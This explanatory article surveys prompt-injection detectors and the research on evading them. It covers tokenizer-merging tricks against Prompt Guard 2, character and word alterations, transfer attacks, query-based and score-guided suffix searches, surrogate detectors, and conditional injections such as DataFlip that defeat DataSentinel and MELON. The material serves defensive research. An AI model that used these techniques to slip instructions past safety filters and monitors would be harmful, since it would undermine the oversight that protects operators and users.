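The new version also has a narrower task. The first Prompt Guard had a separate "injection" label for text that might make a model follow instructions unintentionally. According to Chennabasappa and colleagues, detection this broad caused too many false positives, because the classifier had no information about the user's intentions or the application's purpose. Prompt Guard 2 looks only for explicit attempts to override earlier instructions. An injection phrased as a polite request for something the user never wanted may therefore pass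 without disguise.

On Meta's private English test, recall at a 1% false-positive rate rose from 21.2% for the first Prompt Guard to 97.5% for Prompt Guard 2. Meta attributes the gain to the new training objective, not to the tokenizer. The comparison somewhat favours Prompt Guard 2, because the test consists of direct jailbreaks, which Meta had narrowed the detector to target. On recorded agent runs from AgentDojo, where 17.6% of attacks succeeded without a defence, Prompt Guard 2 reduced that rate by 57%. These tests are static, and Meta warns that attackers may develop methods specifically to get past the detector.

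Chester showed one such method within weeks. Prompt Guard 2's tokenizer considers the different ways of dividing the spaceless text into entries from its vocabulary, and picks the division *t*₁, …, *t*ₖ with the highest total

log *p*(*t*₁) + … + log *p*(*t*ₖ),

where *p*(*t*) is a fixed probability for each entry. Without spaces, "now here" and "nowhere" are the same string. Most of the open target models that Chester looked at have tokenizers that preserve the boundaries between words. An attacker can therefore place a harmless word next to a suspicious one so that the detector's tokenizer merges parts of the two, although the target model still receives both words correctly spelled. Meta has to publish the vocabulary for the detector to run, and Chester searched it automatically for suitable neighbours.

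The detector scored one of the resulting prompts 82% safe and another 99%. A Qwen model's printed reasoning shows that it interpreted the first as a command to disregard earlier instructions. Chester gives no success rate and says he has no formula for prompts that target models will always understand. He could examine every step of the detector but not of the target models, so finding prompts they would understand remained trial and error.

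The first version is still available. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* tells developers to switch and describes the new detector as a drop-in replacement, but installed copies of the old one don't update themselves. In September 2026, the first version's download page, Meta's *Prompt-Guard-86M*, showed about 4.5 million downloads over the previous month. One operator can download a model many times, so this is weak evidence about how many applications still use it.

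### Six detectors compared

Prompt Guard was not unusually weak. In *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails*, Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025) tested it alongside five other detectors, including Microsoft's closed Azure Prompt Shield and Protect AI's open classifier, Protect AI v2. They used 476 injections and 78 jailbreaks, running each set against five of the six detectors. Twelve of their evasion methods change characters, and eight change words.

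Averaged over the character methods, the success rate on injections ranged from about 20% against Protect AI v2 to about 88% against a detector from the company Vijil, with Prompt Guard and Azure Prompt Shield both near 70%. Some combinations of method and detector reached 100%. The hardest of these detectors to evade was thus an open one, and Azure's secrecy gave it no visible advantage. The character methods apply a fixed alteration and need no knowledge of the detector. Their success seems to depend instead on how a detector prepares and learns from text, which differs between products whether or not they are public.

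These success rates also include injections that the detector would have missed anyway. Azure Prompt Shield flagged 58.92% of the unaltered injections, so about 41% got through before Hackett and colleagues had changed a single character. (The percentage corresponds to 383 of 650 prompts and to no whole number out of 476, so they probably measured it on a wider set.) If *m* is the share missed without alteration and *A* the reported success rate, the share of previously flagged injections that the alteration gets through is

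(*A* − *m*) / (1 − *m*),

provided no alteration makes a missed injection detectable. With *m* at 41%, a reported success rate of 70% means that the alteration worked on about 49% of the injections that Azure had been catching. That is still a serious failure, but a smaller one than the headline number suggests.

Hackett and colleagues maintain that the altered prompts remain useful to an attacker, but they did not rigorously measure the effect on a target model. Their results are therefore evasion rates, and full attacks could succeed much less often, particularly with the more heavily altered prompts. Meta had defended the first Prompt Guard on similar grounds, arguing in the model card, which Microsoft's *Prompt Guard 86M* reproduces, that even a detector attackers can evade limits them to prompts that get past both the detector and the target model.

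Four of the five authors list an affiliation with Mindgard, an AI-security company that benefits if existing filters look weak. Anyone can download the open detectors and repeat the tests, so readers don't have to take Mindgard's word for those results. The Azure results are harder to repeat because Microsoft can change the service at any time.

### From an open detector to a closed one

Attackers can also use an open detector to prepare attacks on a closed one. Hackett and colleagues tested this with their eight word-level methods. They ran Protect AI v2 on their own machines to rank the words in each injection by importance, then used the ranking to choose which words to alter when attacking Azure Prompt Shield. The success rate on injections rose for seven of the eight methods, by at most about 17% in relative terms.

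A 17% relative gain would raise a method's success rate from, say, 60% to 70%. This understates the ranking's effect, because injections that Azure already missed count as successes with or without it. If 41 of every 100 injections get through unaltered, the method adds 19 successes without the ranking and 29 with it, an increase of about half. These numbers are only illustrative, and 17% was the best case. For most methods the ranking helped less, and for one it did not help at all.

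Word rankings probably carry over from one detector to another because injections share so much vocabulary. Two classifiers trained on similar attacks are likely to give weight to similar words, even if they have little else in common. An attacker who learns which words matter to one can make a reasonable guess about the other.

Attacks fitted more closely to one detector may transfer less well to others. In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (September 2026), Wen, Liu and colleagues built a probe that detects injections from the activations of Qwen3-4B, a small open language model. They placed it at the 24th of the model's 36 layers, where changing the activations had most reliably stopped the model from obeying an injection. They compared the probe with the first version of Protect AI's classifier, which processes only the text.

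At a threshold with a 5% false-positive rate, the probe caught every plain injection and the text classifier caught 62.5%. The probe also caught every injection under five kinds of disguise, including one that replaces letters with similar-looking digits. A probe at the model's first layer caught only 13.3% of those. A probe at a later layer uses the target model's own processing of the text, so a disguise that the target model can decode is much less useful for evading the probe. This removes most of the mismatch between detector and target model that let disguised text past Prompt Guard.

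Wen and colleagues then attacked their own probe with full access to its weights and the target model's. They used greedy coordinate gradient, which repeats the kind of token replacement described earlier, to find a single suffix to add to every injection. The suffix had to lower the probe's score while the model still obeyed the injection. It cut the probe's recall from 1.00 to 0.48. On the same injections with the same suffix, the text classifier's recall fell only from 0.625 to 0.600.

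*The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026), a study of attacks that make image filters flag harmless pictures as unsafe, reports an even sharper drop. The attacks succeeded between 75.6% and 85.9% of the time on the filter for which an image was prepared, and between 0.7% and 3.7% of the time on the others. The study attributes the difference to the filters' vision encoders, which convert pictures into numbers and vary from one filter to another. The parallel with text is loose, since a tiny change to a pixel has no equivalent in words, but a suffix tuned to one network's numbers could fail on another for a similar reason.

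The two text studies are compatible because they transferred different things. Hackett and colleagues transferred information about which words to alter, which depends on the language of attacks in general, while Wen and colleagues transferred a finished suffix optimised against one probe in one model. An attacker trying to evade a closed detector would do better to start with information about which words to alter, then adapt to whatever feedback the service gives.

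The probe experiment is also too narrow to show that optimised attacks never transfer. Wen and colleagues don't state how many injections they used, and they tried one suffix on one pair of detectors with very different designs. Many open text detectors are closely related. Prompt Guard, Prompt Guard 2 and Protect AI's first classifier all derive from Microsoft's DeBERTa family, so a suffix optimised against one might transfer better to another than it did between the probe and the text classifier. An attacker could also optimise against several detectors at once, though the search would be harder.

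Such a search can also make the injection less effective. In a separate experiment, Wen and colleagues optimised a 20-token suffix on 20 injections, without regard to any detector, and added it to 280 others. The model followed 10% of them, compared with 28% without a suffix. In their attack on the probe, they avoided this by including the target model's compliance in the search, which requires access to that model.

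Operators who fine-tune a public detector on their own data normally leave the tokenizer unchanged, so the private version probably inherits every mismatch like the one Chester found. Fine-tuning does change the weights, so a suffix optimised against the public version might stop working. An operator who installs the public version unchanged lacks even that protection, because the attacker has already tested the suffix on the same detector.

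## How a closed detector can be evaded by querying it

An attacker who cannot get a copy of a detector can still send it texts and learn from its responses. Even if the operator keeps the rules and weights secret, the detector has to treat injections differently from ordinary text, and anyone who sees the difference learns something about what it flags. The drawback for the attacker is that the detector blocks some attempts, and the operator can count them.

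### The search problem

Suppose a detector flags an injection *x*, so that *s*(*x*) ≥ *t*. The attacker is looking for a rewrite *x*′ such that

*s*(*x*′) < *t*, and *x*′ keeps the meaning of *x*.

Querying a detector shows an attacker whether an injection passes it, but the target model must also carry out the instruction. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes an automated rewriter that used only queries to two open detectors, Protect AI v2 and Prompt Guard 2, to turn injections into innocuous-looking prose, raising the detectors' miss rates to nearly 100%. But the rewriting also softened the instructions, and only about one injection in six both passed the detector and worked on the target model.

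A toy detector shows how much an attacker can learn from each answer. It adds up the weights of the words in a text, as the spam filters in Lowd and Meek's experiments did, and flags the text if the total is at least 2.5. Only four words have weights: A has 2, B has 1.5, C has 0.5 and D has −1. A and B might be words typical of attacks, and D a word typical of ordinary letters. The attacker, who knows none of this, starts with the injection "A B C D" and deletes one word at a time to see whether the text is still flagged. The table shows the results for this injection and for a longer one in which A and B each occur twice.

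| Word deleted | "A B C D": score | Label | "A A B B C D": score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | flagged | 6.5 | flagged |
| One A | 1.0 | passed | 4.5 | flagged |
| One B | 1.5 | passed | 5.0 | flagged |
| C | 2.5 | flagged | 6.0 | flagged |
| D | 4.0 | flagged | 7.5 | flagged |

If the attacker can see the score, five queries are enough to rank all four words in the short injection, because deleting a word lowers the score by exactly that word's weight. Deleting D raises the score, so the attacker tries adding a second D. This lowers the score to 2.0, and the text passes the detector with every word of the instruction still in place.

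With label-only access, the same five queries show only that A and B matter. The attacker can't tell which of them weighs more, or that C and D have opposite effects. The attacker now has two texts that pass, but each lacks a word the instruction may need.

The attacker learns nothing from the labels for the longer injection, because deleting any one word leaves the text flagged. Deleting two words lowers the score by at most 4, to exactly 2.5, so the text is still flagged. The attacker could send the original and every version with one or two words missing, 13 different texts, and get the same label each time. With scores, the attacker could still work out all four weights in five queries.

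The attacker can get around this by deleting words until the text passes, then putting the last one back. If they delete A, A and B in that order and the third deletion gets the text through, they know that "B B C D" is close to the threshold. Single deletions from that text are informative again, because removing a B or the C changes the label and removing the D does not. The attacker learns most from labels on texts near the threshold, and can find such texts by gradually changing a flagged text until the detector lets it through.

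Lowd and Meek turned this into a general theory in *Adversarial Learning* (2005). Their attacker starts with one flagged message and one that passes, and can ask for the label of any other. The attacker also assigns each message a penalty, such as how far it departs from the advertisement they wanted to send. A type of filter counts as vulnerable if the attacker can always find a passing message whose penalty is within a fixed factor of the lowest possible, using a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. This is easier than copying the filter, because the attacker needs only one good message and doesn't have to learn how the filter treats all the others. Lowd and Meek gave efficient methods for linear classifiers, such as the toy detector, and tested them on spam.

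Those guarantees don't extend to neural networks, but *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) reports that an automated attack has evaded deployed jailbreak classifiers using only their flag-or-no-flag answers.

### Trying until something passes

The simplest attack is to try new wordings without using the detector's earlier answers to choose them. The odds are the same as for rewordings tested in private. If each wording passes independently with probability *p*, at least one of *k* passes with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, and the attacker needs 1/*p* tries on average. At *p* = 2%, that is an average of 50 tries, of which the detector flags 49. The chance of at least one pass in 50 tries is 63.6%, and reaching a 95% chance takes 149 tries.

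A typical detector does not become harder to evade after repeated attempts. In the setup Shire and Kim assume, the detector receives one text at a time and keeps no record of earlier ones, so it treats the fiftieth rewording of an attack the same as the first. Any reaction to repeated attempts has to come from another part of the system.

Real tries are not independent, though, because rewordings of one injection share an instruction and usually some vocabulary. A detector that recognises one rewording is likely to recognise another. Suppose that *p* is 4% for half of all injections and zero for the rest. The average is still 2%, but the chance of success in 50 tries on a randomly chosen injection drops from 63.6% to 43.5%, and no number of tries can raise it above 50%. Learning from failures raises the chance of success, because each try can improve on the last. The formula is a fair guide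 only for an attacker who draws varied wordings at random and ignores the results.

### What a flagged query costs

Much of what researchers know about label-only attacks comes from work on image classifiers. The attack program changes a picture slightly, sends it to the classifier, observes the label and repeats, aiming for a change so small that the picture still shows what it did before. In *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) report that the first such attack needed over 100,000 queries to find small changes reliably. Later attacks reduced this by a factor of 10 to 1,000. In their tests on a standard image classifier, an attack called RayS needed a median of 328 queries.

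Debenedetti and colleagues argue that the total is the wrong thing to count. A social media site doesn't mind if a user uploads many holiday photos, but it may close the account of someone who keeps uploading banned images. They propose measuring the cost of an attack as

*Q*_total × *c*₀ + *Q*_flagged × *c*_flagged,

where *Q*_total is the number of queries, *Q*_flagged the number that the filter flags, *c*₀ the price of any query and *c*_flagged the additional price of a flagged one. On this measure the existing attacks did badly, because the classifier flagged at least half of their queries. For RayS the share was 74%.

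To estimate how much worse a flagged query is for an attacker than an unflagged one, Debenedetti and colleagues looked at Meta's published rules for its social networks. Meta stops a user from posting for a day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten, but it lets anyone upload 1,000 acceptable photos to a single album. They concluded that a flagged query is between 1,000 and 10,000 times worse. If a prompt-injection service allowed seven flags per account, the attacker who needs 50 tries on average would use up seven accounts.

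An attacker can reduce the number of flags by sending more harmless queries. Attack programs repeatedly have to find where the label changes between an unflagged picture and a flagged one. Suppose there are 10,000 steps between the two. Halving the interval each time finds the point in about 14 queries, and the filter flags roughly half of them. Moving one step at a time from the unflagged picture may take thousands of queries, but the filter flags only the last. A compromise is to take 100 large steps and then 100 small ones, which takes at most about 200 queries and triggers at most two flags.

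Debenedetti and colleagues tried the cautious approach on a commercial service that detects sexual images. Their version of RayS needed 311 queries, of which the service flagged 79. The original needed 225, of which it flagged 172. At seven flags per account, the attacker would need 12 accounts instead of 25. The cautious version is better for the attacker if avoiding a flag is worth at least about one extra query. With other image attacks, however, avoiding flags multiplied the total number of queries by 350 to 1,400.

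These results cover only images. Text is harder to change in small steps, because edits change whole words, while an image can change by one shade in one spot. Text halfway between a business letter and an injection may also be meaningless. An attacker could still start with a harmless document and add the instruction piece by piece until the detector flags it. How many flags this would avoid against a prompt-injection detector is unknown.

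### Searching with scores

A service that returns scores should be much easier to search. Debenedetti and colleagues doubted in 2023 that any security-critical system would reveal its scores, but at least one commercial product used for security now does. TypeSafe's Jev, whose weights are secret, reads a text and a question written by the developer, such as whether an agent's actions are safe, and returns a probability for each permitted answer. Developers use it to sort and route text, and some use it to screen for prompt injections.

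In *FlipJev*, Liu, Wang and Xiao (2026) first tried common injections that tell a model which answer to give. These changed none of Jev's correct answers in 10,240 tests on a set of emails. They then wrote a program that searches for a suffix of up to 32 tokens to append to a text. In each round, the program makes 64 variants of the 16 best suffixes so far by swapping, inserting or deleting words, asks Jev about each variant and again keeps the 16 best. A suffix may not contain any word that names the subject of the question, so the correct answer stays the same.

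With at most 2,000 queries per text, the program flipped 58 of 180 answers that had been both correct and confident, or about one in three. A search took about two minutes and, for an email, cost about $0.10. A static test of the common injections would have made Jev look completely safe.

The timing suggests that the scores contributed much to the attack's success. Most successes came in the second 1,000 queries, with a median of 1,380, as one would expect if the program was building on earlier scores. If every query had had the same chance of success, more than half of the successes would have come in the first 1,000. The success rate was also still rising when the queries ran out, so an attacker who made more queries would probably do better.

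An attacker can also search for one suffix that works on many texts. Liu and colleagues found such suffixes by rating each candidate on its average effect across ten texts. Nine suffixes, one per dataset, flipped 114 of 264 texts not used in the search, while a neutral note irrelevant to the question flipped none. Finding such a suffix could take 50,000 queries, because the program tried up to 5,000 candidates on ten texts each. At the price for emails, that would cost about $2.50, and using the suffix on a new text afterwards requires no queries.

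These figures are limited evidence about prompt-injection detection because the 180 questions concerned subject matter, such as whether a news item was about sport. The test closest to a security filter asked Jev to recognise unsafe behaviour in records of AI agents' actions. Running a separate search for each record flipped 1 of 20 answers on one benchmark and 3 of 20 on another, while reusable suffixes flipped 1 of 30 and 9 of 30, respectively. The experiments also had no target model, so they don't show whether the appended words would interfere with an injected instruction.

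### AdvJudge-Zero and the access it needs

A language model that acts as a judge also computes a score, even if its users see only a verdict. The security company Palo Alto Networks published an attack on such judges, called AdvJudge-Zero, on 10 March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine. *Auditing the Gatekeepers*, the announcement from the company's research group, Unit 42, claims a 99% success rate at bypassing controls and states that AdvJudge-Zero "interacts with an LLM strictly as a user would". If both claims held for closed judges, anyone who could submit a text to one could get it approved.

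Unit 42's own description of the method requires more than that. The program begins with the judge's next-token distribution, which lists how likely each possible next token is. It uses this to find short strings that look natural to the judge, such as headings and list markers. It then inserts each string and measures the gap between the judge's internal scores for "no" and "yes",

*F* = *z*_No − *z*_Yes,

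where a negative value means that the judge approves. A normal user of a judge sees neither the distribution nor *F*.

In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) started their search from the 300 most likely tokens at the first position and built strings of up to seven tokens. They tested the attack on six judges with open weights and state that proprietary systems were outside the study's scope. The attack doesn't need gradients, so it requires less than full white-box access. But an outsider could run it as described only if the service returned unusually detailed token probabilities.

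The judges checked answers to questions, mostly in mathematics, and an attack succeeded if a judge approved a wrong answer. In the main experiment, Li and colleagues replaced the entire answer with one of their strings and counted a success if any string in a large collection worked. The collection for one combination of judge and dataset had 936 strings. By this standard, they succeeded more than 90% of the time for 22 of 24 combinations. The median success rate of a single string was 30.3%. The repeated-tries formula shows how much trying several strings raises the success rate, since ten independent strings, each with a 30.3% chance, would together succeed 97% of the time.

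An attacker trying to get an injection past a judge has to keep the injection, so a fairer comparison is the experiment in which Li and colleagues kept the wrong answer and added the string at the end. The success rate was then 58.1% on Omni-Judge, 27.5% on a small Llama model and at most 23% on the Qwen and Gemma judges. Li and colleagues say they did not try to bypass safety filters. Unit 42 presents bypassing a filter by appending a string to prohibited content as a real-world scenario, but neither publication reports a separate success rate for it.

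Strings found on open judges might still work on a closed one. Li and colleagues tested their strings on four specialised judges that they had not used in the search, again replacing the whole answer. Omni-Judge approved more than 96% of the wrong answers on three datasets and about half on a fourth. The other three judges never approved more than 11%. An attacker with label-only access could therefore try a ready-made list of strings, using one query per string, without knowing beforehand whether the judge was vulnerable. The list might go out of date, though, since Unit 42 claims that retraining a judge on such strings nearly eliminates the weakness.

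### Training a copy

An attacker can train a surrogate detector by submitting varied texts to the real one and fitting a model to its verdicts. They can then test rewrites and calculate gradients on the surrogate in private, as if the developer had published the weights, and submit only the most promising texts to the real detector.

*GradEscape* (2025) describes attacks on a related kind of filter, detectors of AI-written text, including some in which the attacker sees only the detector's labels. With surrogates trained on 2,000 labels, the attacks evaded the real detectors almost as often as they would have with white-box access, and close to 100% of the time on one collection of news articles. The 2,000 texts amounted to a sixth of the detector's training data. Prompt-injection detectors are harder to evade this way, because a rewritten article only has to remain readable, whereas a rewritten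 injection also has to make a model obey it.

*Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack* (Yao, Xia and colleagues, 2025) attempted the same with the safeguards of three commercial systems: ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3. The surrogate was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open language model. In each round of training, the surrogate answered a batch of prompts, and the commercial system rated every answer from 0 to 6 for safety and quality. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the surrogate to earn higher ratings. The program picked the prompts on which the two systems differed most and had the surrogate combine or modify them into new ones, so later rounds concentrated on the disagreements. Both sets of training prompts included harmless requests, mixed with jailbreaks in one set and injections in the other.

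The attack cost less than $85 in fees to the commercial systems, although Yao and colleagues also used four powerful graphics processors of their own. They report that the surrogate matched more than 92% of the commercial systems' rules, based on a multiple-choice questionnaire about ethical values rather than a comparison of verdicts on the same prompts. The surrogate also distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones with 84% to 90% accuracy, but this appears to measure agreement with the labels in the datasets. An attacker needs the surrogate to make the same mistakes as the original, and a surrogate could be equally accurate while making quite different ones.

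Comparing their responses suggests that the surrogate was far from an exact copy of ChatGPT. Llama Guard, a moderation model, gave ChatGPT's responses to jailbreaks an average toxicity score of 0.025 and the surrogate's 0.201. The scores for responses to injections were closer, at 0.164 for ChatGPT and 0.219 for the surrogate.

Yao and colleagues also imitated a commercial chatbot's refusals as a whole, without isolating a detector. A refusal may come from a filter that blocked the request or from the model's own training. They did not test whether prompts that got past the surrogate also got past the original. The study shows that imitating a commercial system's general caution takes few resources, but whether the imitation helps anyone evade a closed prompt-injection detector remains open.

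Debenedetti and colleagues point out that an attacker training a surrogate needs examples of what the filter flags, and so has to send some texts that it will flag. If the detector flagged half of 2,000 training texts and the operator suspended accounts after seven flags, the attacker would need 143 accounts. Queries disguised as ordinary use are less useful to the attacker. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) reports that attempts to copy a model's mathematical ability lost at least 58% of the gain when they escaped all monitoring. An attacker can avoid these flags by using an existing open detector as the surrogate, as Hackett and colleagues did to choose which words to alter in their attack on Azure.

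### Whether the attacker sees a verdict

All these searches depend on getting a response clear enough to act on. *PIArena* (2026), a platform for testing injections and defences, includes an attack that distinguishes three outcomes. If the defence blocks the injection, a language model rewrites it to be subtler. If the injection reaches the target model but the target doesn't follow it, the language model makes it more commanding. If the attacker can't tell what happened, the rewrite is a guess based on whatever response came back. Because the first two outcomes call for opposite changes, an attacker who mistakes one for the other is likely to make the next attempt worse.

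An attacker who hides an instruction in a web page may not know whether an AI system has visited it. According to the news site 150sec, spammers once solved the same problem by putting a tiny image with a unique address in each message. When a recipient opened the message, the email program fetched the image from the spammer's server, so the spammer learned that this version had reached the inbox.

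An attacker can get feedback in a similar way from an injection whose instruction has an effect they can observe, such as a visit to a page they control. If the visit happens, they know that the text passed the detector and that the target model obeyed it. If it doesn't, they learn almost nothing about the detector, even if they know that the application read the page. In the earlier example, 60% of injections evade the detector and the target model follows 8% of those, so the attacker sees no visit after 95.2% of attempts. The detector blocked the injection in 42% of those failed attempts (40 of the 95.2 percentage points), and the attacker would have put the chance of a block at 40% before trying.

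The attacker may not need the target's verdicts, however, because they can often buy the same service. A company that sells a detector to developers has to let customers submit text and see the result, and customers have good reason to test it with attacks. The commercial image detector that Debenedetti and colleagues attacked cost the same for flagged and unflagged pictures, because its customers naturally send it pictures that might be banned. For an attacker with such an account, *c*_flagged may be close to zero, and methods for avoiding flags become unnecessary unless the seller looks for customers who are refining attacks.

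As with a downloaded detector, the attacker doesn't know the operator's settings or other filters, and here they also have to guess which service the target uses. The experiments with Jev give some idea of how much the settings matter. Liu and colleagues tried each suffix they had found for one question and dataset on the other eight datasets, which had different questions. On average, a suffix flipped 18% of the answers, but the one found on a collection of full scientific papers flipped between 90% and 100% on five other datasets, without any queries to Jev about those texts. An attacker could look for such a suffix using their own question, then use it against applications whose questions they had never seen.

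An unknown threshold is less of an obstacle if the service returns scores, because the attacker can keep rewriting the text until its score is far below any threshold an operator would plausibly choose. If the service returns only labels, the attacker can't tell a text that barely passes from one that passes easily, so a rewrite that works on their own account may fail against an operator with a stricter threshold.

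## Detectors that depend on a secret

Operators who keep a detector closed try to hide everything about it, but attackers can still learn a good deal from its answers. Cryptographers aim to hide only the key, a short random value that a cipher uses to scramble each message. In 1883, the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key, an idea now called Kerckhoffs's principle. Designers can publish such a cipher for others to check, because knowing how it works doesn't help anyone who lacks the key. If a key leaks, its users can pick a new one and keep the cipher.

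A detector that met Kerckhoffs's standard would stop attackers who knew everything about it except a small secret, which the operator could change at will. A detector's weights can't serve as that secret, because changing them means retraining the detector. DataSentinel and MELON, two defences published in early 2025, each contain a secret that might seem to serve this purpose.

### Known-answer detection

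DataSentinel is a form of known-answer detection, an idea that Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *DataSentinel*, trace to a 2022 Twitter post by Yohei Nakajima. The detector gives a language model a trivial task with a known answer and checks whether the suspicious text distracts the model from it. For a text *x*, the steps are:

1. The operator generates a random string *k*, for instance seven letters long, which serves as the key.
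2. The detector writes a test instruction *d*(*k*), which tells a language model to repeat *k* once and ignore the text that follows.
3. It appends *x* and sends everything to a detection model *g*, which can be a different model from the target.
4. It looks for *k* in the reply.

The rule is:

flag *x* if *k* does not appear in *g*(*d*(*k*) + *x*).

In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, *x* is a sentence from a film review, and the detection model repeats the key. When they add a request to judge the sentiment of a second review, the model answers "negative" instead of repeating the key, so the detector flags the text.

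The method detects injected instructions by checking whether a language model obeys them. Replacing a word with a synonym can get an injection past a pattern list, but not past this method if the detection model still obeys the injection. An attacker is very unlikely to guess the key, since there are 26⁷, or about 8 billion, strings of seven letters.

Ordinary language models are not very good at this test. Liu and colleagues found that known-answer detection with an untrained detection model flagged up to 10% of clean texts, depending on the task, and missed up to 21% of injections from one optimised attack.

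### Training a model to be easily distracted

To fix this, they fine-tuned the detection model to be more vulnerable to injections, so that it would leave out the key whenever a text contained an injection. To also catch attackers who knew about the test, they set up the training as a game against a simulated attacker.

Let *K*(*x*) measure how far the detection model is from repeating the key when it reads *x*, and *T*(*x*) how far the target model is from carrying out the attacker's task. The attacker looks for an injected text *x*′ that makes both numbers small. The defender adjusts the detection model so that *K* is small for clean texts and large for *x*′. Together, they form a minimax problem:

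min over *g* of { average of max over *x*′ [−*K*(*x*′) − α*T*(*x*′)] + β × average of *K*(*x*) }.

The maximum is the attacker's best move against the current detection model, and the minimum is the defender's best reply. α sets how much the attacker cares about getting the target model to follow the injected instructions, and β sets how much the defender cares about avoiding false alarms.

Training approximates the solution by alternating between the two sides for three rounds. In each round, greedy coordinate gradient, the token-replacement search that Wen and colleagues used on their probe, finds a string to place in front of an injected request. The detection model is then updated 500 times. Training takes about three hours on one GPU and costs about $0.90.

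To keep the search manageable, Liu and colleagues let the simulated attacker change only this string and kept the request after it in plain words. By the end of training, the string was gibberish, so the detection model probably never trained on an injection that discusses the test in ordinary language. Later attackers wrote injections of that kind.

In Liu and colleagues' own tests, DataSentinel flagged at most 1% of clean texts on any task and missed at most 7% of the injections from nine existing attacks. They also tried three attacks adapted to the detector, assuming that the attacker knew everything except the key, which they likened to the standard assumption in cryptography. DataSentinel caught every injection from the two handwritten attacks. The third attack optimised the whole text against made-up keys. It usually got past the detector no more than 6% of the time, but it succeeded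 87% of the time when the application's task and the attacker's task were both sentiment analysis. In that case, the attacker can change the answer with data alone, so the text need not contain an instruction for the detection model to follow.

### Passing the test without knowing the key

An attacker can make the detection model repeat the key without learning what it is. *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues, 2025) points out that the key sits in the same prompt as the attacker's text, so the text can refer to it. The paper's attack, DataFlip, tells a model to repeat the key if its prompt contains the test, and to carry out the attacker's task if it does not. The detection model repeats the key, so the text passes. The target model's prompt contains no test, so that model carries out the attacker's task.

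Choudhary and colleagues divide the detector's misses into two kinds. Let *a* be the probability that the detection model follows the test instruction despite the injection, and *b* the probability that it follows the injection. The probability of a miss is

*a* + *b* × *I*,

where *I* is 1 if following the injection produces the key and 0 if it does not. For an ordinary injection, *I* is 0 and only *a* matters. DataFlip makes *I* equal to 1. If *a* is 1% and *b* is 95%, the detector misses 1% of ordinary injections and 96% of conditional ones. DataSentinel's training lowers *a* by raising *b*, so the same training that helps against ordinary injections makes the detector more exposed to this attack.

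Choudhary and colleagues checked that DataSentinel's detection model was following the injected instructions by testing 500 random keys with an instruction to output the key followed by a particular word. The model produced both 94.8% of the time. In full attacks with seven kinds of injected task, the detector caught between 1.3% and 12.7% of injections for six of them, and 53.5% for summarisation, the task used in its training. With sentiment analysis as the injected task and Claude 4 Sonnet as the target model, the attack succeeded 88.8% of the time, compared with 93.8% when there was no detector. The attack required no access to either model's weights and no automated search.

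One of Liu and colleagues' handwritten attacks used the same conditional idea, also with sentiment analysis as the injected task, and DataSentinel caught it every time. DataFlip's version evaded the detector 93.7% of the time. That version stated the condition more explicitly and replaced the whole document, whereas Liu and colleagues kept the clean text in front of the injection. An attacker who controls only part of a web page may therefore do less well than these figures suggest. The contrast also shows that a defender learns little from testing one wording of an attack.

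Choudhary and colleagues go too far when they conclude that the fine-tuning does not make the detector more robust. They base this on a comparison with the untrained version of the same model, which missed only 4.5% to 11.7% of DataFlip injections. But the untrained model also flagged 79% to 100% of clean texts, depending on the task, which makes it unusable as a filter. It caught the attack mainly because it rarely repeated the key.

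Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (October 2025) got past DataSentinel in another way in *The Attacker Moves Second*, a study of attacks adapted to twelve defences. They used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write text that would switch an application from sentiment analysis to spam detection, or the reverse. The attacking model received the method section of the DataSentinel paper and, after each attempt, a score based on how likely the target model was to give the desired answer and how likely the detection model was to output the key. The attack bypassed the detector in every case, and the target model performed the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as without a defence.

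The successful text that Nasr and colleagues print doesn't mention a key or a test. It presents the attacker's task as the main job and the user's task as a step towards it. The detection model apparently did not treat this as a competing instruction, although the target model did. Calculating the score requires the detection model and a key, but anyone who has downloaded DataSentinel can practise with keys they make up. A text that passes with many random keys will probably also pass with the operator's.

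### MELON's second run

MELON protects AI agents, which act by calling tools such as an email program. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, start from the observation that a hijacked agent's next action depends mostly on the text it has just read and very little on the user's request. If a web page makes an agent send an email, the agent would probably send the same email for a user who had asked for something else. MELON tests for this by running the agent again without the user's request:

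1. The agent reads what its tools have returned and proposes its next tool call, which MELON holds back.
2. In a second run, the same model receives the same tool outputs with a dummy task in place of the user's request, such as summarising the content and following any instructions in it.
3. MELON stores every tool call that the second run makes, including those from earlier steps, because a hijacked agent may finish the user's task before it starts on the attacker's.
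4. It converts the calls into embeddings and stops the agent if the proposed call is close enough to a stored one.

When the document is harmless, the second run usually makes no tool calls, so MELON has nothing to match. The extra run roughly doubles the number of model calls.

In static tests with four common attacks on AgentDojo, MELON reduced the average attack success rate from 16.06% to 0.24% on GPT-4o and from 28.50% to 1.27% on Llama-3.3-70B. It also stopped nine (9.28%) of GPT-4o's tasks that contained no attack. Zhu and colleagues argue that these nine were real risks, because the users had told the agent to carry out unchecked instructions from an outside source. Of 66 missed attacks they examined, 73% achieved their goal through the agent's written answer, for example by persuading the user to buy something expensive. MELON cannot catch these attacks because it compares only tool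 calls.

MELON's secret is its dummy task, which an operator could change as easily as a key. Zhu and colleagues tried four alternatives, including translation and grammar checking, and the success rate of the strongest attack on GPT-4o stayed between 0.95% and 1.43%.

### What knowing the design added

Nasr and colleagues attacked MELON with an automated search in which a language model proposes injections, the program tries them on the defended agent, and the results guide the next proposals. The search covered 80 AgentDojo scenarios, with up to 800 tries for each. On Llama-3.3-70B, it succeeded 76% of the time when the attackers had no information about MELON and 95% when they had full knowledge of the paper and code.

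The informed search quickly found a conditional injection, similar to DataFlip, that tells the model to ignore the attacker's instructions if it is only summarising. Nothing directed the uninformed search towards such injections, but according to Nasr and colleagues, it found by chance some that triggered the harmful tool call only when the user's real request was present.

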